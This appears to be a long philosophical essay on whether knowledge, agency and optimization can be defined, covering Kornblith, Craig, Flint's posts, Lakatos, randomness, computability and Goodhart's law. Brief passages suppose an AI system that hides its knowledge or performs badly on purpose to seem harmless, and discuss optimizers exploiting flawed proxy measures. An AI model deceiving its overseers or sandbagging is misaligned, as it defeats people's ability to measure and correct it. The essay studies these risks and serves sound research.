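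Roth, who is sympathetic to a scientific approach to philosophy, doubts that knowledge explains anything here. Once we have observed that ravens steal eggs when they can, saying that they know something about hawks doesn't help us predict what they will do. Roth also objects that reliable systems share no physical feature, whereas all samples of water share a molecular structure. We can tell that a system is reliable only from how well it works. This second objection may set too strict a standard, since biologists group very different organs together as eyes because of what they do. The first is more serious, because Kornblith's whole case depends on knowledge explaining something.

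Ethology also seems unable to answer a question about luck. Suppose a plover hears a bush rustle and believes that a fox is behind it. The wind moved the bush, but there happens to be a fox there too. The belief is true and comes from a generally reliable ability. Someone who wants to explain why plovers have good hearing has no reason to treat this case separately, because one coincidence makes no difference to the history of the species. Kornblith could count the plover as knowing, or say that its hearing was not reliable in the relevant way, but the science gives him no reason to choose between them. His change of target may have made Gettier's problem less important without solving it.

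### One kind of knowledge or many

Even if ethologists have found a natural kind, it may not be the one philosophers wanted to define. According to *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* (2002), the second chapter of Kornblith's book, reliably produced true belief is what everyone has always meant by "knowledge". Critics object that people who use language can reason logically in ways that other animals can't, and that this reasoning affects even the beliefs people form without reflecting. Human and animal knowledge might then be different kinds. Kornblith replies that philosophers have exaggerated the powers of reflection, which depends on ordinary causes and can be as unreliable as any other mental process.

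Other sciences also use the word "knowledge". *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* regards Kornblith's theory as promising but argues that some of these uses depart from reliabilism, so there is more than one natural kind of knowledge. Kusch (2013), in *Naturalized Epistemology and the Genealogy of Knowledge*, reaches a similar conclusion from Boyd's account of natural kinds. Boyd allowed each discipline the kinds that its explanations need, and he counted capitalism and even Napoleon as natural kinds. Some sociologists study knowledge as whatever a community collectively accepts, which may be false. Kusch argues that, on Boyd's account, knowledge in this sense has as good a claim to be a natural kind as the reliable true belief that ethologists study. Kusch and McKenna (2025), in *Kornblith, Naturalism, Relativism*, go further and argue that Kornblith's own commitments should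 make him open to many kinds of knowledge, including some that do not require truth.

Before we can study knowledge as chemists studied acids, we have to decide which thing in the world to study. *A Naturalistic Epistemology*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that there are too many candidates besides Kornblith's. For example, true belief of any origin and confident belief are both real phenomena. The natural way to choose between them is to ask which one people mean by "knowledge", but that brings back the judgments about cases that Kornblith wanted to leave behind. The rock collector has less of a problem, because the samples are on the table and chemical tests can sort them.

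### What the concept is for

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig still studied the concept of knowledge, but he asked why people have it at all instead of how to analyze it. He thought the usual search for an analysis restricted its subject arbitrarily and relied on risky assumptions.

Kusch describes Craig's method as building a simplified model, much as a scientist might. The model is a small community of people who can talk and cooperate face to face. They differ in their skills and what they have seen, so each needs information from the others. Someone who wants to know where the tigers are must find a person who is likely to be right. Craig proposed that the core of our concept of knowledge comes from this need to mark good informants. He did not mean that such a community existed in prehistory, since people everywhere are still often in this situation.

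Craig then made the model more realistic. People pass information on to strangers, who may use it for purposes the first informant never considered. People therefore want informants who would be good enough for almost anyone, which raises the standards for knowledge. He called this process *objectivisation* and pointed out that many other concepts have developed similarly.

If Craig is right, the definitions that followed Gettier's paper were all partly correct. A good informant usually has reasons, uses a reliable method, stands in some causal relation to the facts, and would have given a different answer if the facts had been different. Each of these is a useful sign that someone is worth asking, but none is always present or always enough. Zagzebski's Mary would give a true answer to a caller who asked whether her husband was home, but only by luck, and nobody who could see the whole room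 would recommend her as an informant that evening. Craig did not expect any list of necessary and sufficient conditions to fit the concept exactly, so on his account every analysis should have counterexamples.

Craig also thought that knowledge is something we mark out by using a concept we made to meet certain needs. Water, by contrast, existed before anyone had a word for it, and its nature determines our concept of it. Furniture is like knowledge in this respect. A chemist could discover that a clear liquid everyone took for water is something else, but it is hard to see what a scientist could discover about chairs and tables that would show they had never been furniture.

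Kornblith replied that a thing can meet human needs and still be a natural kind. Gold, for example, has an important social role, which its natural properties, such as its rarity, partly explain. He adds that animals have knowledge but do not recommend informants to one another. Kusch thinks the two views are closer than this suggests, because on Boyd's account human interests help determine which natural kinds there are.

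The main difficulty for Craig is that people also use the concept of knowledge for other purposes. Kusch mentions Klemens Kappel's suggestion that its main purpose is to mark the point at which we can stop inquiring. Kornblith would emphasize explaining behavior. Each proposal can be made plausible, so to test them we would have to derive different predictions about how people use the word "know". This is slow, but it is a better way to choose between theories than another fake-barn counterexample. The answer would still be about the concept, not about what goes on in an animal or a machine.

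### Knowledge as a physical quantity

Alex Flint, who had earlier defined optimization by the behavior of whole systems, wanted a definition of knowledge that anyone could apply to a machine. In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of six posts, Flint asks what it means physically for knowledge to accumulate somewhere. Suppose a sealed shipping container holds animals, plants and computers, and somebody says knowledge is building up in one corner. Flint wants a way to check this claim without first assuming which things in the container are agents or computers.

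In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) explains why this would be useful. If a robot vacuum cleaner had unexpectedly learned a lot about human psychology, its owner might want to switch it off. Asking the machine what it knows will not work if it is deceptive, so engineers would have to look inside it. Flint also suspects that knowledge separates agents from simpler optimizing systems. Of the optimizing systems in his earlier essay, the team building a house gathers knowledge as it works, but the ball and the square-root program do not. He considers four definitions of knowledge, looking for one that gives necessary and sufficient conditions, the form of definition epistemologists had wanted.

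On the resemblance definition, knowledge accumulates in a region if the region comes to look more like its surroundings. This fits a sheet of paper on which a sailor draws the coastline, but the definition is too strong because it excludes a computer that stores the same map as a pattern of electric charge, which looks nothing like a coast.

**Mutual information.** Two things have mutual information if learning the state of one reduces our uncertainty about the other. In symbols,

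I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H, the entropy, is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify a state. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places in the container, so that finding it takes three questions. A computer's memory is blank at first, and the mutual information is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. The computer then finds the object with a camera and records the place. There are now eight possible states of the memory, but each goes with only one place, so the mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. This works however the computer stores the record.

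Unfortunately, it also applies to almost everything else. The light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case and leaves tiny traces there. Flint's best-known example is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light from the Earth alters the rock's surface, so over time the rock gains an enormous amount of information about human affairs. Flint denies that it gains knowledge.

Other influences can scramble these traces so that they give no information about any single fact, but Flint's definition concerns information about the surroundings as a whole. Suppose a lamp flashes when the object is on the left, but a hidden coin toss decides whether to reverse the signal. The flash by itself gives no information about the object. It still gives one bit of information about the object and the coin together, and the coin is part of the surroundings.

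**Digital abstraction layers.** The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, which engineers sort into two groups, "high" and "low". Anyone who knows the group for every cell can predict the computer's next step without knowing where any electron is. Flint calls such a grouping a digital abstraction layer and proposes to count only the information in the layer. His proposal excludes the rock, whose scattered traces form no such system, and includes computer memory and DNA.

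However, by this definition, a computer that stores everything from a video camera has more knowledge than a person who understands what they see but forgets most of it. Thinking also doesn't count as gaining knowledge, because a model worked out from a recording can't contain any information about the world that the recording lacked, and it usually contains less. Yet the owner of the vacuum cleaner would worry much more about a model of human psychology than about hours of stored video.

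**Effect on action.** In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint tries to measure knowledge by how far it commits a system to one state of the world. He imagines two self-driving go-karts. One uses a camera to plan each turn, and the other goes straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects itself. Just as each enters a right turn, we swap the track for one that turns left. Suppose the planning kart usually takes such a left turn in 4 seconds but now needs 7, because it had prepared for the wrong turn. The bumping kart takes 9 seconds either way. By this measure, the planning kart had gathered knowledge of the track because the swap slowed it by 3 seconds, while the bumping kart had gathered none. Adding a video recorder to the bumping kart wouldn't change this result, so the definition avoids the problem with the camera.

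Flint thinks the definition fails for a ship that sinks after its crew has drawn an accurate map of a coast but before anyone has used the map. Nobody acted on the map, so by this definition the crew gained no knowledge by drawing it.

| Definition | Case | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Map in computer memory | Too strong |
| Mutual information | Rock in orbit | Too weak |
| Information in a digital abstraction layer | Video recorder | Too weak |
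| Effect on action | Map on the sunken ship | Too strong |

### A new target and the same method

Flint found the philosophical literature disappointing, although he had relied mainly on one encyclopedia article about it. He complained that philosophers were preoccupied with the meanings of words like "know" and "believe", and that they assumed there are subjects who have beliefs instead of starting from a physical world and asking where knowledge appears in it. The first complaint resembles one that Kornblith, a professional epistemologist, had made nineteen years earlier. The second is more original, since even Kornblith starts with animals that have beliefs.

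But Flint's six posts repeat, on a small scale, the pattern of the thirty years after Gettier. He has no way to measure whether a rock has knowledge, so he too relies on judgments about cases. When a commenter on *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* argued that mutual information was the right definition after all, and that the rock does have knowledge, no measurement could settle the disagreement.

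Flint's judgments may not be consistent. He says we could board the ship and recognize the map as knowledge, whether or not anyone ever used it. A reader of *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* pointed out that we could also open the go-kart's recorder and find an accurate record of the track. If unused information counts as knowledge on the ship, it should count in the kart. The reader suggested that the real difference is how much calculation someone would need to make better decisions with each record. Another reader thought we call the map knowledge because we expect somebody could read it.

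Flint hoped that practical aims would keep him out of "an endless maze of philosophical examples and counter-examples", and in places they helped. He defended his judgment about the ship by arguing that a vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology is a concern before it acts on the model, so if a definition requires action, we would recognize the knowledge too late. He told the commenter who defended the rock that he wanted to know what an AI system could *act* on, even if this stretched the ordinary meaning of "knowledge". Neither reason depends on our intuitions about the word. But he did not replace the word with the thing he needed to measure, so he still relied on judgments about cases, though his practical aims influenced them.

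### What would make the inquiry empirical

An empirical inquiry would need a result that could count against a definition regardless of what anyone thought about the cases. Suppose one vacuum cleaner has stored a thousand hours of video of a household, and another has kept only a short model of when each person uses each room. We tell both to clean the kitchen when nobody is about to come in, and give them a second to make each decision. If mutual information measured what the owner is worried about, the machine with the video should do better. If the machine with the model does better, mutual information is the wrong measure for this purpose, and we can learn this without asking whether either machine "knows" anything.

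In the same experiment, the first machine might catch up with the second if it had a week to process its video. What a record enables a machine to do would then depend on how long the machine has to calculate, so a useful measure would have to include that time. The map on the ship would also stop being a puzzle. We could say, without deciding whether the map was knowledge, that it would be very useful to a navigator who had it and useless at the bottom of the sea.

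Flint's worry about deception limits this approach. A machine might do badly on purpose to seem harmless, so its behavior can't be the only test. Engineers could first check a measure of a machine's internal states on simple systems they built themselves and have no reason to distrust, then apply it to systems they don't understand. People normally come to trust instruments this way, but it assumes that what holds for the simple systems also holds for the others.

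Someone still has to choose the tasks, and that choice depends on what they want to use the measure for, as Craig would expect. But once the task and the time limit are fixed, whether the machine with the video does better is an objective fact.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

Kornblith's approach would suit agency best if agents formed a natural kind, and researchers disagree about whether they do. On Boyd's account, a cluster of properties can be a natural kind even if it has no sharp boundary and some things have only some of the properties. This supports the commenter who answered *Agency is not a natural kind* by comparing agency with categories in biology.

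On that account, the dispute depends on whether the properties of agents go together, and why. These might include having a model of the surroundings, planning several steps ahead, finding another route when something blocks the first, and keeping the same goal in new situations. If finding two of these in a system made the other two much more likely, "agent" would support predictions in the way a natural kind should. If they occurred independently, measuring each one separately would be better than asking which systems are agents.

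The answer could differ between animals and machines. Natural selection may have kept these properties together in animals because an animal that plans also benefits from a model of its surroundings and from lasting goals. Engineers may reward an AI system for planning on one narrow task without rewarding lasting goals. A category that works well for ravens could therefore mislead an engineer who finds planning in a neural network and assumes the other properties are there too.

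## Mathematical definitions that settled after counterexamples

The argument from precedent rests on the failed attempts to define knowledge, and the failed attempts to define causation seem to strengthen it. But failed attempts alone can't show how they differ from successful ones. Mathematicians have also proposed definitions, met counterexamples and tried again, and some of the resulting definitions have lasted.

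### Euler's formula and the picture frame

A polyhedron is roughly a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if such a solid has V corners (vertices), E edges and F faces, then

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retells the history of this formula as a classroom argument, with the real mathematicians in the footnotes. The teacher starts from a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave in 1811:

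1. Imagine that the surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only F has changed, so V − E + F should now be 1. For the cube it is 8 − 12 + 5.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

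A picture frame does not satisfy the formula V − E + F = 2. If the frame is a block with a square hole through it, made of four strips that meet in diagonal joints at the corners, it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F = 0. If we ignore the joints and count the front and back as one ring-shaped face each, the total is 2 again, but only by coincidence, because the hole lowers it by 2 and each ring-shaped face raises it by 1.

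| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Frame with joints | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Frame without joints | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

A pupil called Delta defends the formula by redefining "polyhedron" after each counterexample. He says the hollow cube is two polyhedra, because a polyhedron is a surface and this solid has two surfaces. To exclude the frame, he requires that every point in space lie on some plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon, which is impossible for points in the hole. The French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières actually proposed this in 1890. Lakatos points out that it also excludes some dented solids that have no hole, so the repair was too strong, like many repairs to the definition of knowledge. Another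 pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula, which would end the dispute but make the theorem worthless.

The teacher asks instead which step of the proof fails. The frame fails at step 1 because, as Bağçe and Başkent (2009) explain in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, it would inflate into a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, so we can't stretch it flat after removing one face. The small cube on the larger one fails at step 2 because a single cut across a ring-shaped face doesn't divide it in two. The teacher turns both steps into conditions, so that the formula holds for anything that we can stretch flat after removing a face and in which every diagonal cut divides a face into two pieces.

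Unlike Delta's clauses, these conditions explain why the formula holds where it does. They also cover cases nobody had considered, such as a globe with a political map on it, if no country surrounds another. Later mathematicians found that a surface with h holes like the frame's has V − E + F = 2 − 2h if none of its faces is ring-shaped, so the frame, with its total of 0, became an example of a more general theorem.

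Lakatos admits that he tidied up the history, and no one settled what "polyhedron" ordinarily means. One of the pupils in his dialogue argues that the concept produced by the proof replaced the old one. Epistemologists who wanted to capture the ordinary concept of knowledge couldn't have accepted such a replacement. They also had no theorem about knowledge, so they couldn't look for a better definition by finding where its proof failed on Gettier's cases.

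### Random sequences

If fifty coin tosses alternate between heads and tails, most people suspect a trick. But a fair coin is just as likely to produce this sequence as any other sequence of fifty tosses. So probability theory alone doesn't define randomness for a single sequence.

In 1919 the Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises proposed a definition for infinite sequences, which we can write as 0s and 1s. A sequence is random if:

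1. the proportion of 1s approaches a fixed limit;
2. the proportion approaches the same limit in any infinite subsequence chosen by a rule that decides whether to include each toss before seeing it.

The sequence 010101… meets the first condition, since the frequency of 1s approaches one half, but fails the second, since choosing every other toss can give only 1s. Von Mises was thinking of gamblers, whose systems for choosing when to bet never beat the casino in the long run.

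If "any rule" means any rule at all, the definition is too strong. Every sequence has a list of the places where its 1s occur, and "choose exactly those places" is a rule. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) describes how Abraham Wald repaired the definition by allowing only a countable family of rules, meaning rules that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed allowing only the rules that a computer program could follow.

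By then Jean Ville had shown that the definition was also too weak. In 1939 he proved that for any countable family of rules, some sequence passes them all although its 1s never outnumber its 0s. The construction is simple for a finite number of rules. We group the places in the sequence by which rules would select them, and within each group we write 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Each rule then selects a combination of these alternating groups, so half the terms it selects are 1s in the long run. But every group starts with a 0, so the 1s never get ahead, whereas with a real coin the lead would keep switching between 1s and 0s.

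Ville also gave an argument based on betting, which doesn't rely on how odd the sequence looks. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and may not borrow. If the lead of the 0s grows without limit, she can bet a dollar on 0 at every toss, and her fortune will always be one dollar plus the lead. If the lead instead keeps falling back to some lowest level, she can wait until it reaches that level and bet on 0 without risk, because the next toss can't be a 1. She doesn't know which will happen, or what the lowest level is, but she can divide her dollar among strategies for all the possibilities, and one of them will make her fortune grow without limit.

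Ville called a fair betting strategy of this kind a *martingale*. If m(x) is the gambler's money after the tosses x, then

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1)) / 2

so what she gains if the next toss goes one way equals what she loses if it goes the other. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, report that Ville brought martingales into probability theory in order to improve von Mises's definition. Not everyone saw the need. William Feller, reviewing one of Ville's early papers, could find no good reason for the change. One could also say that von Mises only wanted the properties that probability theory requires, not everything we expect of a coin.

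In 1966 the mathematician Per Martin-Löf published a definition that answered all such objections at once. A random sequence should have every property that a sequence of fair tosses has with probability 1. Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet, because differing from a particular sequence is such a property, and no sequence differs from itself. Martin-Löf therefore required only the properties that have an *effective test*. This is a program that takes any positive number ε and lists finite beginnings of sequences, with a total probability of at most ε, so that every sequence lacking the property starts with one of them.

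For example, one test catches the sequences in which every even-numbered toss is a 1. If ε is 1/1,000, the program lists all the 20-toss beginnings in which the ten even-numbered tosses are 1s, and their total probability is 1/1,024. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if no effective test catches it. Only countably many programs exist, so the sequences they catch have a total probability of zero, and nearly all sequences are random. Martin-Löf also proved that one universal test catches every sequence that any other test catches.

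### Equivalent definitions and Schnorr's objection

Other mathematicians defined randomness by compression or by betting. By the compression definition, a sequence is random if no program can print a beginning of it that is much longer than the program itself. By the betting definition, a sequence is random if no betting strategy, or martingale, of a certain class can win unlimited money against it. By the mid-1970s, mathematicians had proved that both definitions pick out exactly the Martin-Löf random sequences. *Randomness* (2015) credits Claus-Peter Schnorr with the compression theorem, and he also proved the betting theorem.

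A small example shows why the definitions agree. Twenty coin tosses have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible results. Suppose a short program lists 1,024 of them. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing one of these. A gambler who spreads a dollar equally over them at fair odds will have $1,024 if one occurs. Anyone who has the program can identify that result by its place in the list, which takes 10 bits instead of 20. A simple but improbable pattern, a large win and a short description therefore always occur together.

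Martin-Löf proved that the first version of the compression definition was so strict that no sequence met it. The definitions became equivalent only after the way of measuring a description's length was revised. They are therefore somewhat less independent than they look, though the example suggests that the connection between them is real.

Schnorr objected that Martin-Löf's definition relies on martingales whose values a program can approximate from below without ever establishing how close the approximation is. A gambler might therefore never find out how much to bet. Schnorr thought a sequence should count as non-random only if some effective procedure would reveal the fault. He allowed only tests whose total probability a program can calculate to any desired precision, so more sequences count as random under his definition.

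The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* gives good reasons to doubt his alternative. In one of the sequences it admits, the even-numbered tosses determine the odd-numbered ones and vice versa. Another fails von Mises's own selection condition. We also don't usually think a property is absent just because nobody could detect it.

Martin-Löf's and Schnorr's definitions of randomness can both be stated in terms of the slopes of functions. A number is Martin-Löf random exactly when every computable function of bounded variation (one whose rises and falls add up to a finite amount) has a definite slope at that number. The same is true of Schnorr randomness for a different class of functions. In *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, Zaffora Blando (2015) examines whether either of these definitions,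 or a stricter one, is the correct one. She finds the case for each inadequate and recommends accepting several notions of randomness.

*On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) goes further and argues that we should judge these definitions by whether they capture what is typical in theorems like those about slopes, and not by the intuitive concept at all. In a 2021 paper listed on PhilArchive, Christopher Porter denies that the equivalences show that the definitions capture the intuitive concept. He seems right, since equivalent definitions could all miss it in the same way. Mathematicians have settled which theorems go with which definition, so they can disagree about which one deserves the word "random" and still use each other's results.

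### Turing's person with a pencil

Computability is a clearer success. Mathematicians had long recognized mechanical methods, such as long division, without a definition of them. But in the 1930s some of them wanted to prove that no mechanical method could solve certain problems, and for that they needed a definition. An obvious candidate was the class of primitive recursive functions, which we build up from counting by simple kinds of repetition. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann had published a counterexample, a function that anyone can calculate by following rules but that grows too fast to belong to the class.

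Church proposed that the calculable functions are those expressible in his lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions. Kurt Gödel found this thoroughly unsatisfactory when Church suggested it to him around 1934. Gödel soon described another class, the general recursive functions, whose values follow from systems of equations, but he was not convinced that it included every calculable function either. Church and his student Stephen Kleene then proved that the two classes were the same. Kleene also tried to refute Church with the standard method of listing all the functions in the class and defining a new one that differs from each of them somewhere. He found that this failed because no mechanical method can pick out the definitions that always produce an answer.

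Even this agreement didn't persuade Gödel. Both definitions fitted every known example, but they might have left out the same undiscovered methods.

In 1936 Alan Turing started from a person calculating with a pencil on squared paper. He argued that:

- the person can use only a finite number of different symbols, since with infinitely many, some would look almost exactly alike;
- they can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance;
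- they can be in only a finite number of relevant states of mind;
- what they do next depends only on their state of mind and the symbols they see, and each step makes only a small change.

A simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape can imitate anyone who works within these limits. Turing then proved that his machines compute exactly the functions that Church had defined. Emil Post independently arrived at almost the same model in the same year.

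This did persuade Gödel. Turing had derived his definition from assumptions about what a person does when calculating, so a skeptic had to say which assumption was false. Gödel later questioned whether a mathematician can have only finitely many states of mind, but he was asking what minds can do in general, not what someone can do by following rules mechanically. The claim that Turing's definition captures every mechanical method is now called the *Church-Turing thesis*. It is not a mathematical statement that anyone could prove, but a convincing counterexample would refute it, and nobody has found one.

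"Mechanical method" was once an informal idea that people could recognize but not define, much like "agent". It was later defined exactly, so an idea of that kind can have an exact definition, and thinking about the concept can produce a definition that many people accept.

### Whether optimization and agency show the same signs

These histories suggest three signs that a definition will settle:

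- definitions that people reached independently turn out to coincide;
- theorems about other things depend on it;
- there is some way to test it besides asking people about cases.

We should treat them as grounds for optimism but not as a guarantee, because they come from successes chosen in hindsight. Some also appeared late, as mathematicians took more than fifty years to get from von Mises to the equivalence proofs.

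Existing definitions of optimization cover different systems. Flint's definition includes a ball rolling into a valley, but MEG, the measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues, gives the ball a score of zero because the ball has no choice of actions. Filan's bottle cap meets the comparative definition but neither of the other two. We learn little from Beckers's proof that two definitions of causation are equivalent, because the same two people wrote both definitions.

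Theories of rational choice have converged more successfully. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. Leonard Savage reached the same result in 1954 without assuming given probabilities, and *Optimisation Measures* arrived at expected utility from requirements on a measure of optimization. These results describe how a consistent agent chooses, but they don't determine which things are agents. If utility can depend on every detail of what happens, even a rock maximizes a utility function that is highest when the rock stays where it is.

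We can apply the second sign with a step from Lakatos's method, which *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes. Mathematicians check whether a new concept appears in the proofs of other theorems, and a concept that appears in several of these proofs may be of basic importance. The theorems about MEG don't yet show that it meets this standard, because they mostly describe MEG itself.

A theorem that Jonathan Richens and colleagues published in 2025 comes closer. They define a competent agent as one that can reach any goal in a large class, including goals with many steps, with nearly the best possible chance of success. They prove that such an agent must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, which can be extracted from its choices. This gives a reason for two properties people associate with agents to occur together, which bears on whether agents form a natural kind. The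 theorem doesn't determine whether a system that pursues a single narrow goal is an agent.

An argument like Turing's, about the limits on anything that steers, might provide a test that doesn't rely on intuition. In 2000 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit of this kind. Suppose eight lamps are each on or off at random, and a controller that wants them all off can flip any of their switches. If it can't see the lamps, its chance of success is 1 in 256 whatever it does. If it can see three of them, it can make sure those are off, which raises its chance to 1 in 32. Success is eight times as likely, a gain of three bits, which is exactly how much information the controller received. In general, a controller must use information about the thing it controls to reduce uncertainty more than the best fixed action would.

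An engineer could use this test to separate the ball from a robot that pushes it. The valley always acts on the ball in the same way, so unlike a robot with a camera, it has no information to lose. The test would also count a thermostat as steering, though people may or may not want to call that agency. It can't show whether a system would keep the same goal in new surroundings, which was Filan's concern.

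## Whether failures on contrived cases matter when optimization seeks them out

No definition of optimization yet shows clear signs of becoming standard, so researchers may have to use definitions that get some cases wrong. That can be sensible. For example, a definition of knowledge that fails only on barn façades will hardly ever mislead a court or a teacher.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory*, around 2011, Tyrrell McAllister wrote that "You can always cook up an improbable counterexample to any definition." He gave one for Nozick's sensitivity definition, in which someone foolishly believes everything in a book by a habitual liar who, for some reason, can't help telling the truth about the color of his mother's socks. The reader's belief about the socks meets all of Nozick's conditions but doesn't seem to be knowledge. McAllister thought that most people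 should spend their time on something else. Another commenter replied that we should ask how believing a book works as a general method, in which case the example doesn't count against Nozick's definition.

This defence assumes that strange cases stay rare. Barn façades are rare because hardly anyone has a reason to build one. But a film company that buys the cheapest thing that looks like a barn from the road will nearly always get a façade.

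### Choosing the best of many

Suppose an engineer wants a harmless program and has a definition of "harmless" that gives every program a score. The engineer generates programs at random and runs the one with the highest score. One program in 1,000 is harmful, but the definition wrongly gives it a higher score than any harmless program. The engineer will run a harmful program whenever the sample contains at least one of these. For a sample of n programs, the chance of that is

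1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Programs compared | Misclassified programs score highest | Misclassified programs score like the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

The definition is correct for 99.9 percent of programs in every row. In the middle column, the engineer finds the definition's mistakes by looking harder for a good program.

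The right-hand column shows that the results depend heavily on how well the misclassified programs score. If they score no better than others, searching longer doesn't make the engineer more likely to pick one. Gettier's own cases are more like this. Smith's evidence about the Ford is no better than the evidence for many things people really know, so a search for the best-supported beliefs would not tend to find beliefs like his. A search for the easiest way to meet the definition might, because supplying a true answer and a convincing justification separately can be easier than making one depend on the other.

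Many measures fall between the two columns. Suppose a program's score is its true value plus a random error, and that value and error follow the same bell curve. The best-scoring of 10 programs will then have a true value about 1.1 standard deviations above average, and the best-scoring of 1,000 about 2.3. The score overstates how good the chosen program is, but a longer search still finds a better one. If errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, the top-scoring program in a large sample will probably have won because of an enormous error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common such extreme errors are, and distinguishes cases where pushing a measure too far is merely useless from those where it does harm.

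A search can also find mistakes that random sampling would almost never find. A thief who guesses whole codes for a ten-digit lock faces ten billion possibilities. If the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right, the thief needs at most a hundred tries. Training a neural network is more like the second case, because each small change that raises the score becomes the starting point for the next. Training may therefore well find a type of failure that occurs in only one in ten billion random programs, if the score rises steadily on the way to it.

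### Goodhart effects

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its connection with the goal:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors, as in the bell-curve example.
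- **Extremal:** very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the measure no longer tracks the goal.
- **Causal:** someone changes the measure without changing the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks instead of teaching them more.
- **Adversarial:** somebody with other aims exploits the measure. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

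Extremal effects matter most for definitions that fail only on remote cases. Some arise because the measure was too simple. Suppose a farmer finds that one bag of fertilizer adds 0.95 sacks of grain and two bags add 1.8, and concludes that each bag adds roughly a sack. If x bags really add x − 0.05x² sacks, this rule is nearly right for small amounts. But the total gain peaks at ten bags, falls to zero at twenty, and becomes a loss of 15 sacks at thirty. Others arise because conditions change at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for.

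*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that this kind of failure often comes with little or no warning. The farmer's rule looks better and better as long as the farmer uses only one or two bags. Similarly, a definition of agency may fit every system built so far and still fail on the first system trained to score well on it. Philosophers' odd cases are useful here because they at least test a definition outside its ordinary range.

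### A measure that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several features of the world but gives a robot a score that includes only some of them. All of these features compete for limited resources.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, that revenue and quality start at 3, and that diversity and well-being start at 6. The total value is then 18. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so the score they optimize is only revenue plus quality. At first the total value rises too, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four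 features are 5. But the score is then only 10, and it can still rise if diversity and well-being fall. It reaches its maximum of about 14.1 when revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total value is then also about 14.1, down from 18 at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, it drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from an omitted feature and use it to raise the score. They also show that optimization eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off if an omitted feature can fall far enough and, roughly, if no feature can rise or fall forever without breaking the resource limit or lowering the total value.

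The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, we care about happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. Maximizing happiness alone leaves x at about 4.25 and y at zero. The condition holds whether someone starts with 3 of each or 2 of each, but the first person's total drops from 6 to 4.25, while the second's rises from 4 to 4.25. Beauty can't fall far enough to do the damage that the theorem describes. The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, even though optimizing a partial measure can still do harm when there is one.

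Neth proposes another condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum now and any possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. Given the theorem about omitted features, optimizing the score must then eventually leave us worse off. The inference is so short that the condition comes close to assuming its conclusion. The condition is still useful because we can check whether any gain could make up for losing an omitted feature altogether, without having to measure that feature exactly.

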